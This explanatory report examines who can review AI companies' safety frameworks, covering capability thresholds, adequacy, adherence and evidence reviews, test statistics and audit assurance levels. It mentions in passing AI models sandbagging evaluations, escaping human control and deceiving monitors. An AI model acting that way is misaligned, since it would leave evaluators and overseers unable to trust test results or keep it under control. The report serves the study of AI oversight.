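# Outside Scrutiny of AI Companies' Safety Frameworks: Who Can Do It and What It Requires

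## What safety frameworks are and who reviews them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The usual risks are help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. All three are frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. Each company writes its own framework, applies it to its own models and revises it when it sees fit. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to build on these documents, which makes it much more important whether anyone outside the companies can judge them, and what skills, access,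 money and legal powers that would take.

### One threshold, step by step

Under most frameworks, if a model turns out to be capable of something dangerous, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. The level of ability that triggers this rule is called a capability threshold. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, surveyed the twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine had such thresholds. Eleven had rules for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model. All twelve described some safeguards on release and some form of accountability, and eight described when the company would stop developing a model.

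OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only risks of "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For biological and chemical weapons, for example, the feared outcome is more frequent terrorist attacks by non-state groups using known agents. OpenAI therefore sets its "High" threshold at the point where a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, people with only a basic technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same novice could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

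Developers then test the model. OpenAI commits to running evaluations during development and before release, and to drawing out the model's full ability, since a weaker test would understate the danger. Its own staff develop or choose the evaluations. According to METR, other developers have worked with biologists to write questions and compared the model's answers with those of experts. Anthropic has also run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices.

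If the model crosses the threshold, OpenAI requires security controls that meet its "High" standard, as well as protections against misuse before anyone outside the company gets the model. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews whether the protections are sufficient. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that the group can recommend release or ask for further tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership may accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

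The level above "High" is "Critical". In biology, a model would reach it by, for example, enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. At this level, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Outsiders have no vote at any of these steps, and someone has to interpret key terms such as "meaningful" and "sufficiently". Other companies also set different thresholds for the same danger. Anthropic's 2025 threshold covered people with an undergraduate science background who could make or obtain a weapon and deploy it, while OpenAI's covers only creating one. Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI, while OpenAI measures it against the tools available in 2021. A test result that is conclusive under one framework may therefore be of little use to a reviewer under another.

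### From company policy to legal text

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September of that year. On 27 October, days before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which listed nine practices for developers. The first, "responsible capability scaling", was in effect a safety framework. Developers would assess the risks, set thresholds in advance, tie specific safeguards to each one, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were missing. The document also proposed a standard for thresholds that bears directly on outside review. A threshold should rest on observations so specific that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met it. OpenAI's threshold of "meaningful" assistance falls some way short of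 that standard. The government also acknowledged that the science of testing was too young for any fixed set of tests to detect all the identified risks reliably.

Companies were slow to follow at first. *AI Safety Policies*, a review by the Cambridge-based Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, compared company policies with the British list. At the time, only Anthropic had released a policy on capability scaling. OpenAI released its first version in December 2023.

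The larger push came at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Under the full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories agree to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep the risk below them. In paragraph VIII they also agree to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. Because of the words "if at all," a company could keep this commitment by answering that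 none of them take part.

According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed at the close of the summit to develop shared risk thresholds, which would give reviewers a standard that no company had written.

By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. Ten were among the sixteen original Seoul signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI), and the other two were Magic and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists four signatories that had not published one: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the remaining two signatories, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

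Companies keep revising their frameworks. METR's index lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February 2026 onwards. Google DeepMind (2025) published a revision of its framework in September 2025 and added a new type of capability level the following April. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so the worked example above may soon be out of date. A reviewer therefore first has to establish which version was in force on the date in question.

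These voluntary frameworks are now part of the law. Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, and signatories must give a framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. New York and Illinois also have laws that refer to such documents. An official may therefore have to decide whether a company has broken a commitment it wrote itself, which will not be easy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework under the Californian law.

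### Adequacy, adherence and evidence

Reviewers of a framework can do three different jobs. They can judge whether the framework would keep risk acceptably low if the company followed it (an adequacy review), check whether the company did what it undertook to do (an adherence review), or check whether the tests and claims the company reports under the framework are sound (an evidence review). The Seoul signatories made similar distinctions in paragraph VIII of their commitments. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) also separate adequacy from adherence, which they call compliance, in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*.

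A company can pass one of these reviews and fail another. The framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and METR found no capability thresholds in it. Cohere could pass an adherence review by keeping every promise in the framework. But as protection against catastrophe, the framework would fail an adequacy review, because nothing in it would trigger stronger safeguards if one of Cohere's models became able to help a novice make a pathogen. How much that matters in practice depends on how capable Cohere's models are.

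The evidence can be wrong even when the framework is sound and the developer follows it. Suppose a developer runs the biology test its framework prescribes, finds the model below the threshold and releases it. The result is wrong if the testers prompted the model badly, or if the model performed worse in the test than it would in real use. OpenAI lists this second behaviour, called sandbagging, among the capabilities it is studying. In either case the developer has broken no rule, and a reviewer who checked only whether the test took place would not find the error.

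A recent case suggests that adherence, which looks like the simplest of the three jobs, is hard to check from outside. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at that level, the first the company had ever put there. The April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that point until it has specified safeguards to a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its tightened security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Whether a partial pause was enough depends on what OpenAI had specified by then, and when. Readers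 of public reporting can raise that question, but answering it with confidence probably requires internal records.

Vague wording makes it even harder to check whether a company is following its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps like pausing development. If a company promises only to consider a pause, a reviewer can hardly show that it broke the promise. Judging whether a framework is adequate is similarly hard when the company never states how much risk it will accept. Its choice of safeguards then sets that level implicitly, and outsiders have no stated figure to dispute.

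### The five parts of reviewing capacity

To do these reviews, a body needs expertise, access, authority, resources and independence, which together make up its reviewing capacity.

Expertise is the knowledge needed to reach a sound judgement, and different review tasks call for different kinds. A reviewer needs biologists and people who know how to test models to tell whether a biology test measures anything real, but needs someone closer to an auditor to trace whether a committee met before a release.

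Access is what the reviewer can see. Homewood and colleagues sort this information into four kinds, each deeper inside the company than the last. Structural information covers published policies and organisation charts. Procedural information covers internal reports and system documentation. Operational information comes from interviews with staff and shows whether people follow the procedures. Technical information covers the models, monitoring systems and code themselves.

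Authority is the right to demand that material and to attach consequences to a finding. The right may come from a statute or a contract with the company. Homewood and colleagues consider outcomes ranging from the company publicly acknowledging that a review took place, with no delay to a release, to the company holding back a release until it complies fully.

Resources are money, staff, computing power and time. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), a paper on the Seoul commitments, lists relevant information, including which outside bodies a developer has contracted for testing, what support they have, and how many weeks or months they will get.

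Independence is freedom from the company's influence over the findings. It depends on who chooses and pays the reviewer, who can end the reviewer's access, and who decides what is published. By 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati firm G42 had committed to commissioning reviews of their adherence to their own frameworks. That is more than most companies had done, but a company that commissions a review also selects and pays the reviewer.

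### Who the reviewers are

Regulators such as the AI Office receive frameworks by law, while government institutes test the models themselves. The best known of these institutes is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI, which was called CAISI until autumn 2026. AISI prioritises chemical, biological and cyber misuse and effects on society, but it is not a regulator. Companies can also ask such bodies to evaluate their models. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before release.

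Legislators can question governments publicly, with mixed results. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a July 2025 question to the British government about how it would help ensure that the Seoul signatories honoured their commitments. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected them to do so, and that AISI had ongoing discussions with all major developers about their frameworks. She did not cite a check of any particular company.

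Rating groups grade companies from the outside. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, covers six domains of company practice in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Such groups have little evidence about whether companies follow their frameworks. In the Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), the rating "substantially implemented" was based on a company's own survey response, and for other companies the extent of implementation was "not clear".

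Rights organisations seldom employ biologists or model testers, but they can contest which harms a framework covers. Of the frameworks METR compared, only Cohere's and Nvidia's mention unlawful discrimination, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm excludes anything short of mass casualties or enormous economic loss.

| Reviewer | Examples | Reviews it is placed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | AI Office | Adherence; adequacy where the law sets a standard; evidence if they have technical staff |
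| Government testing institutes | AISI, CAISSI | Evidence, by testing models directly |
| Legislatures | UK Parliament, US Congress | Adherence, through questions and hearings |
| Non-profit evaluators | METR, Apollo Research | Evidence; adherence if the company opens its records |
| Rating groups | SaferAI, Future of Life Institute | Adequacy, from published texts; adherence as far as public records reach |
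| Academics | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Adequacy; evidence where companies publish their methods |
| Rights organisations | Civil liberties and consumer groups | Adequacy, above all which harms a framework omits |
| Commercial auditors | KPMG, NCC Group | Adherence |

Some of these bodies could work together. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a Big Four accounting firm with an organisation that evaluates models. In the most thorough version of their review, an accounting firm works with domain experts, uses all four kinds of information and repeats the process every twelve months.

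## What a reviewer must know and be able to see

A developer might claim that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. Under most frameworks, this claim determines whether the model needs stronger safeguards before release. Checking it requires expertise in threat modelling, biology, model testing, statistics, information security, organisational auditing and law. Very few organisations have staff who cover all of these areas.

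### From the attacker to the test

Nobody can test the claim until someone has specified the attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker already knows, what equipment and money they have, which agent they want, and where they would get stuck without help. OpenAI's "High" threshold, for example, concerns novices and known agents, so a test built around it gives little information about what a trained virologist could do with the same model. The choice of attacker also determines how hard testers must try to draw out the model's abilities. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, allows limited effort if the attackers are unsophisticated but calls for the best known techniques if they are sophisticated.

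Testers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises meant to require the same abilities. *Safety Cases* (2024) lays out the resulting argument, in which every step must hold. A red team, meaning a group that plays the attacker, designs tasks so that a model that fails them could not carry out the attack either. The developer shows that the model fails them, even after extra training on worked examples. The developer must also show that this training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, and that the model will remain incapable by a comfortable margin while it is in use.

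Only someone who knows the science can judge whether a proxy test measures the ability to create a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, notes in its report on third-party assessments that a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure that ability or merely general microbiology. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that results on proxy tasks do not always predict what happens when people use AI for real decisions. It suggests that researchers first check whether a proxy predicts results on similar tasks, for instance with an R² above 0.25. R² is the share of the variation in those results that the proxy accounts for, so a proxy could pass this check and still leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained.

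A reviewer also needs a baseline to compare scores with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its biology and chemistry test results only with those of other Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the humans had taken a harder version of one test. A reader of the original chart would have seen a modest improvement on the previous model and could easily have missed that the new model was performing at expert level.

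The next skill is elicitation, getting a model to show its full ability. A model that refuses to answer can look much like one that does not know. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) mentions developers that report results only for models with safeguards on, which makes the models look less dangerous than they would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. To tell refusal from ignorance, a reviewer needs a version of the model without those safeguards, and preferably the ability to train it further.

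The format of a test can also hide ability. OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3 gave that model and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Each question asked for one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later ran both models on a harder form that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier form may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI had also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not fully explain why the gap appeared.

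### What "no successes" can prove

Now suppose the testers make 20 attempts at a proxy task and the model fails every time. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

The result is therefore compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in seven. With 300 attempts and no successes, the limit falls to 1.0%. The rule of three gives a quick approximation of this limit: divide 3 by the number of attempts. The usual textbook formula for a margin of error is useless here, because with no successes it gives a margin of zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this warning to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who wrote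 in 1983 about how to interpret a count of zero.

Testers can use the same arithmetic to work out how many attempts they need. If a model gives working help in 2% of attempts, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.98^100), but 20 attempts have only a 33% chance. A team that stops at 20 will therefore report "no successes" for this model about two times out of three.

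Detecting rarer failures requires far larger tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand. On StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 test prompts, that model would give no harmful answers 73% of the time. Cutting the chance of missing the failure to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight sets in the review has 2,100.

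A reviewer who learns only that there were "no successes" cannot calculate any of this, because the number of attempts is missing, and does not know what counted as a success. A model that completes nine steps out of ten scores zero, just like one that fails at the first. The testers may have counted refusals as failures, or given the model too little time. They may also have decided when to stop by looking at the results, and then the simple formula no longer applies. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the same limit for software that detects AI-written text, requires testers to fix the number of trials in advance. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit over many repeated tests, and the paper cautions against reading it as the probability that the true rate is below the limit.

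The formula also gives the wrong limit if the attempts are not independent. Suppose the 300 attempts are really 20 prompts, each reworded 15 times. If all 15 versions of a prompt succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect made 20 attempts, and the limit is 13.9% instead of 1.0%. A mistake that affects every attempt is worse, because the limit accounts only for chance in the sample. If the testers used the same poor prompting method throughout, the model may have failed all 300 times for that reason, and another 3,000 attempts with that method would not help.

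Even a correct limit of 1% needs interpreting. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on the risks from AI agents that work through a task in stages, argues that a clean test record limits the risk of a whole campaign only if one also has a model of the consequences of failure. A 1% chance may be reassuring if a failed attempt wastes months of laboratory work or alerts the police, but much less so if it wastes only a few seconds at a keyboard. Heavy use can also turn improbable events into "eventual certainties", according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). The statistician therefore has to go back to the threat modeller before either can judge whether the limit is low enough.

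A recent trial shows how a small sample can lead to too strong a conclusion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether a new model, Beam, helps novices more than another model, Kimi K3, in planning the reconstruction of a virus that could be used as a weapon. The developer acknowledges that without laboratory work the trial cannot measure hands-on skill or show whether the plans would work. It also mentions the small sample and a significant outlier, then concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". But the small sample is equally a reason to doubt that conclusion. Comparing two models also does not show how much either one helps a novice who would otherwise have no AI. The developer does treat the trial as one piece of evidence among several.

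### What reviewers need from the developer

To find problems like these, an outsider needs the details of the test. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies and drew up a reporting checklist called STREAM. Under STREAM, developers should report the threat model, the number and type of questions, the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, the uncertainty and a human baseline. They should also state what result would have shown their conclusion was wrong. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and include that body's statement in the report. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a bad test can still meet its requirements.

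Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025 and came out before STREAM. Seven of the 23 criteria went unmet in all three reports, including those for full details of elicitation and the conditions that would falsify a conclusion. Outsiders could check some of the reasoning, but they could not tell whether the testers had drawn out the models' full ability, which is the most important thing to know about a claim that a model can't do something.

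Reviewers would still need access to the model itself even if companies' documents were better. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides what evaluators need into access to the model, information about it, and time, and proposes access levels that correspond to the requirements of the EU Code of Practice. Time is easy to overlook, but a team with three days of access is unlikely to make 300 careful attempts at a difficult task.

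Even a sound test covers only the model that was tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a reviewer can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the company. The company may use a riskier model internally than the one it offers to the public. It may have changed the filters, tools or instructions since the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to harm as part of a larger system that carries out long chains of actions. An organisational auditor would ask for a list of the company's models, compare the tested version with the released one, trace who approved the release and interview the people involved.

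Information security matters most when a company's safety claim rests on safeguards. If a model lacks the ability to help with a weapon, a thief gains no more from it than a customer would. But if the model has the ability and the company relies on filters to block it, anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters, so the reviewer must also assess the company's defences against theft. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken intellectual property related to AI research from at least two frontier companies. Reviewers also need good security, because the questions and answer keys of a biology test can be hazardous.

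The lawyer must first establish what the company has claimed. "Cannot help", "no material uplift" and "below the High threshold" are three different claims, and a framework may attach consequences only to the last. The law also restricts who may see the company's material. Export controls can bar foreign nationals from some of it, and privacy and trade-secret rules restrict access to other parts. Auditors may also fear that a company will sue them over an unfavourable finding.

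### Reviewing whether a company followed its framework

Homewood and colleagues consider six kinds of firm that could act as auditors. They rate each on knowledge of AI, experience of risk management and of compliance reviews, reputation, and ability to handle sensitive information. No kind of firm rates highly on everything. The Big Four accounting firms get the top rating on everything except knowledge of AI, where they get the lowest. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier models well but have no experience of compliance reviews. Security auditors can protect secrets but know little about frontier AI. Specialist AI auditors know rather more about AI but have weak security. Management consultancies are much like the Big Four but have less experience of compliance reviews. Law firms are used to internal investigations, and legal privilege can protect their findings,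 though it could also keep those findings from the public. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and at least one of the researchers works for METR, which they rated.

How much of the biological claim the reviewer can check depends on which records they see. With organisation charts and board minutes, the reviewer could confirm that a safety committee exists. Approval emails would show whether the committee approved this release. To judge whether the committee had good grounds for its decision, the reviewer would need the test results and system logs, which Homewood and colleagues class as highly confidential.

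The reviewer also has to turn the framework's promises into criteria that can be checked. The simplest method is to grade each promise as written, but the grades are imprecise when the promises are vague. Homewood and colleagues prefer a control framework, a tool from financial and security auditing. For instance, it turns a promise to keep a safety case accurate after release into a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has named two people to monitor the safety case and whether it reviews the threat model every quarter. This makes the findings more specific, but the company may write the list itself and could choose easy questions.

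After the review, the company can choose to publish nothing, a bare statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with planned changes. It can also give different readers different versions. In the most thorough option, the public gets the summary, while government bodies, major customers and industry groups get detailed results in confidence. In the nuclear industry, a plant may disclose that its peers have reviewed it but keep the results confidential, so outsiders learn very little.

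Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because research in other fields has found that employees do better work when they expect an audit. Reviews would also give some assurance to boards, outsiders and rival developers. Rivals might feel less pressure to rush if they had evidence that their competitors were keeping their safeguards.

Reviewers can leak secrets or create new openings for attackers. By one count, third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In another case, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach data belonging to the bank Capital One. The proposed safeguards are to log what reviewers read, limit each person's access and keep the most sensitive papers in supervised rooms. Reviews also take money and staff time, perhaps too much for small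 developers. Larger developers can save effort by appointing a single contact and reviewing themselves first.

Other problems can affect the quality of the findings. An auditor who wants to keep a client may be too lenient, so Homewood and colleagues advise against hiring one that also sells the company other services. They suggest replacing vague promises with rules that specify a trigger and a response. They also propose anonymous reporting, private interviews and whistleblower protection, because employees may keep quiet if they fear retaliation or have a financial stake in a release.

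These answers are sensible, but most come from other industries and nearly all depend on the company's cooperation. A company that wanted little scrutiny could choose what Homewood and colleagues call the minimalist approach, in which an accounting firm reads high-level documents, the company publicly acknowledges the review, and no release has to wait for the result. Such a review would reveal almost nothing about the biological claim.

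### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a more demanding review, frontier AI auditing, in which outsiders verify a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Such an audit would combine an evidence review with an adherence review, and would include an adequacy review wherever a suitable standard exists. Because audits differ in depth, they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on a finding.

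| Level | Typical length | Access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with filters on or off; some internal information; key staff | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the documents; any concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals; safety documents; decision records; samples of logs; interviews across several teams | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
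| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; checks on hardware; unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

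The paper describes the costs as loose estimates. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it described AAL-1 as achievable and predicted that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year. It described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible for the time being.

For the claim about biological weapons, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. The sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that the model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is a "no successes" report, and without the number of attempts a reader cannot tell whether it rules out a success rate of 1% or only one of 14%. At AAL-2, the auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, and check that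 the model they examined is the one in use. AAL-1 is a low minimum for a claim with such serious consequences, although it is better than relying on the company's word.

Brundage and colleagues also argue against leaving this work mainly to governments. Audits require deep technical specialisation and sustained access to confidential material, and the models change quickly. They contend that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to match the industry's pace. They also worry that having governments conduct audits as well as make and enforce the rules would give one institution too much power over AI. They oppose a purely private system too, and would have governments set minimum standards for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent audits.

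The argument about concentrated power has some force, but the argument about expertise is weaker than it looks. Private reviewers draw on the same small pool of people as governments, and Homewood and colleagues note that evaluation organisations have limited capacity. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators could use models only through the same interface as other customers, whereas some government institutes had tried deeper access, including to internal documents. They also report that AISI and its American counterpart, then called CAISI, found problems that developers fixed before release. They think government involvement is probably necessary at AAL-4. Their best practical point is that a private body can offer salaries that a ministry cannot. Some of them also work for METR and Apollo Research, which could expect to carry out such audits.

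### Who decides how deep a review goes

The Frontier Model Forum takes a narrower view, supporting outside assessment "where appropriate" as a complement to a company's internal work. An assessor may confirm the company's results, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks. Under its approach, the developer decides when to bring assessors in and how deep the assessment goes, and assessors receive only the minimum information necessary. The Forum thinks a targeted check may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. Its report does not cover broader auditing or regulatory compliance.

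Both sides would match the depth of a review to the risk, and both complain that the field lacks standards and experts. The Forum is right that access has drawbacks. Every additional person who can see a company's weights or security plans adds to the risk of a leak, and spending a million dollars to audit a weak model would be wasteful.

Under the Forum's approach, a model far from a threshold gets a lighter review, but the evidence that it is far from the threshold comes from the developer's own tests. If those tests understate the model's abilities, which is the kind of error an evidence review most needs to catch, the model will get less scrutiny. An outside body could avoid this problem by briefly testing every new frontier model itself and using the result to decide whether to look further.

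The o3 virology case supports each side on a different point. An outsider who reran OpenAI's test with the same questions and scoring would probably have got the same 59% and confirmed a misleading result. SecureBio found the improvement by using a harder format, without needing the company's internal records. That favours the Forum's view that different methods can matter more than deeper access. But SecureBio's result came after OpenAI had published its own, too late to inform the release. A reviewer needs the freedom to choose the method and access to the model early enough to use it, and under the Forum's approach both depend on the developer.

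An adherence review requires records and interviews, because testing cannot show whether a committee saw the results before it approved a release. A rule that limits reviewers to the minimum necessary information is risky if the company alone decides what is necessary. The table below lists the bodies best placed to do each kind of review.

| Review | Skills | Access needed | Kind of body that has both |
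|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Threat modelling, science of the hazard, risk analysis, law | The framework, the reasons for its thresholds and the level of risk the company accepts | Universities and policy institutes, for published texts; regulators with specialist staff, if they also obtain the unpublished reasoning |
| Evidence, from documents | Science of the hazard, test design, statistics | Questions, elicitation methods, number of attempts and full results | Government testing institutes; non-profit evaluators working with biosecurity specialists |
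| Evidence, from new tests | Elicitation, science of the hazard, statistics, information security | A model without safeguards, the ability to train it further, and several weeks before release | Government testing institutes and a few non-profit evaluators, where the developer agrees |
| Adherence | Organisational audit, law, enough knowledge of AI to understand the records | Approval records, logs, test results and staff interviews | An accounting firm and an evaluation organisation working together under contract |
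| Whole company, including possible deception | All of the above, plus computer forensics and hardware security | Continuous access to models, computing records, staff and premises | None yet; probably a group of auditors with government backing |

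## Scores given to published frameworks

Anyone can read a published framework, so grading the text is the one kind of review that needs neither the company's permission nor a legal power. Small groups of researchers have been doing it since 2023. Their percentages and letter grades depend heavily on the standard the graders use, so they are less precise than they look. Anthropic got 82% in the first of these exercises and 34% in a much more detailed one two years later, and most of that drop probably comes from the change in standard.

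### The first exercise, in 2023

In October 2023, six leading companies released their safety policies on the same day that the UK government published a list of 42 practices for developers. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared the policies with the list in the few days left before the summit. Fifteen researchers took part, including alignment researchers, forecasters, experts on regulation and people who work on language model security. A company got 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it "maybe" met and 0 for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people assigned and checked each score independently, and the group put its spreadsheet online so that readers could try their own scores.

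Anthropic scored highest, at 82%. Google DeepMind and Microsoft scored 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. On the 84-point scale, 75% and 74% are one point apart, so OpenAI would have tied with Google DeepMind and Microsoft if the graders had changed one "fails" to a "maybe".

These totals are a poor measure of safety frameworks, because five of the six companies didn't have one yet. Microsoft reached 75% even though its answer on responsible scaling only referred to a policy that OpenAI had not yet published. Every practice had equal weight, so a company could make up for the lack of a framework with good answers on less important practices. All six got full marks for conducting safety research, and the graders suspected that the government had worded that item too broadly.

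Anthropic lost most of its points on audits of its input data. It seemed to have thought the government's question was only about its users' data, when it also covered training data. The graders could see the misunderstanding in the text but could not find out whether Anthropic audited its training data, so the low mark was only for its answer.

The exercise showed that a group of qualified people could compare six companies in days using only public documents. The graders called it a rapid review and asked others to do more detailed ones.

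### A rubric for judging frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven criteria for judging a framework, divided into 21 indicators. The first two criteria concern adequacy, the next three adherence, and the last two whether third parties can give assurance about either. Some of the criteria can be assessed from a published text much more fully than others.

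| Criterion | Question | What a reader can learn from the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Whether the company explains its reasoning, but seldom whether the reasoning is right |
| Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? | Whether it includes safety margins, backup measures and regular revisions |
| Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | Little, because skills and budgets are internal matters |
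| Compliance | How likely is the company to keep them? | Who is responsible, but not what incentives those people have |
| Empowerment | Do the staff who carry it out have enough resources and autonomy? | Very little |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | Almost everything |
| External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? | Whether the company promises this, and sometimes whether it happened |

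Graders give a framework a letter from A to F on each of seven criteria. An A means the framework fully satisfies the criterion, any further improvement would be marginal, and the company's effort clearly matches the stakes. A C means it satisfies the core of the criterion, but with notable room for improvement and slightly too little effort. An F means it fails the criterion completely and needs work on almost every part. Alaga and colleagues advise against combining the seven letters into a single grade, since that would hide the differences between them.

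The Cambridge graders had asked whether companies met a government's list. This rubric instead sets an absolute standard, so a framework could match the best practice in the industry and still score badly on credibility. Alaga and colleagues mention that an ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone had formally verified that it was safe.

The paper suggests three ways of applying the rubric. In a survey, independent experts grade the framework and explain their grades, and the organisers report the average and the spread. More than 20 participants would be best, but they would probably be hard to recruit because few people have the expertise and the form takes a long time. A Delphi study adds a second round. Participants read one another's reasons anonymously, discuss them in a workshop and may then change their grades. This takes longer, and participants may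 move towards the most prominent expert's view even when someone else has the better argument. The third method is an audit, in which the graders also see confidential information and talk to key staff. Graders would need this access to say much about feasibility or empowerment.

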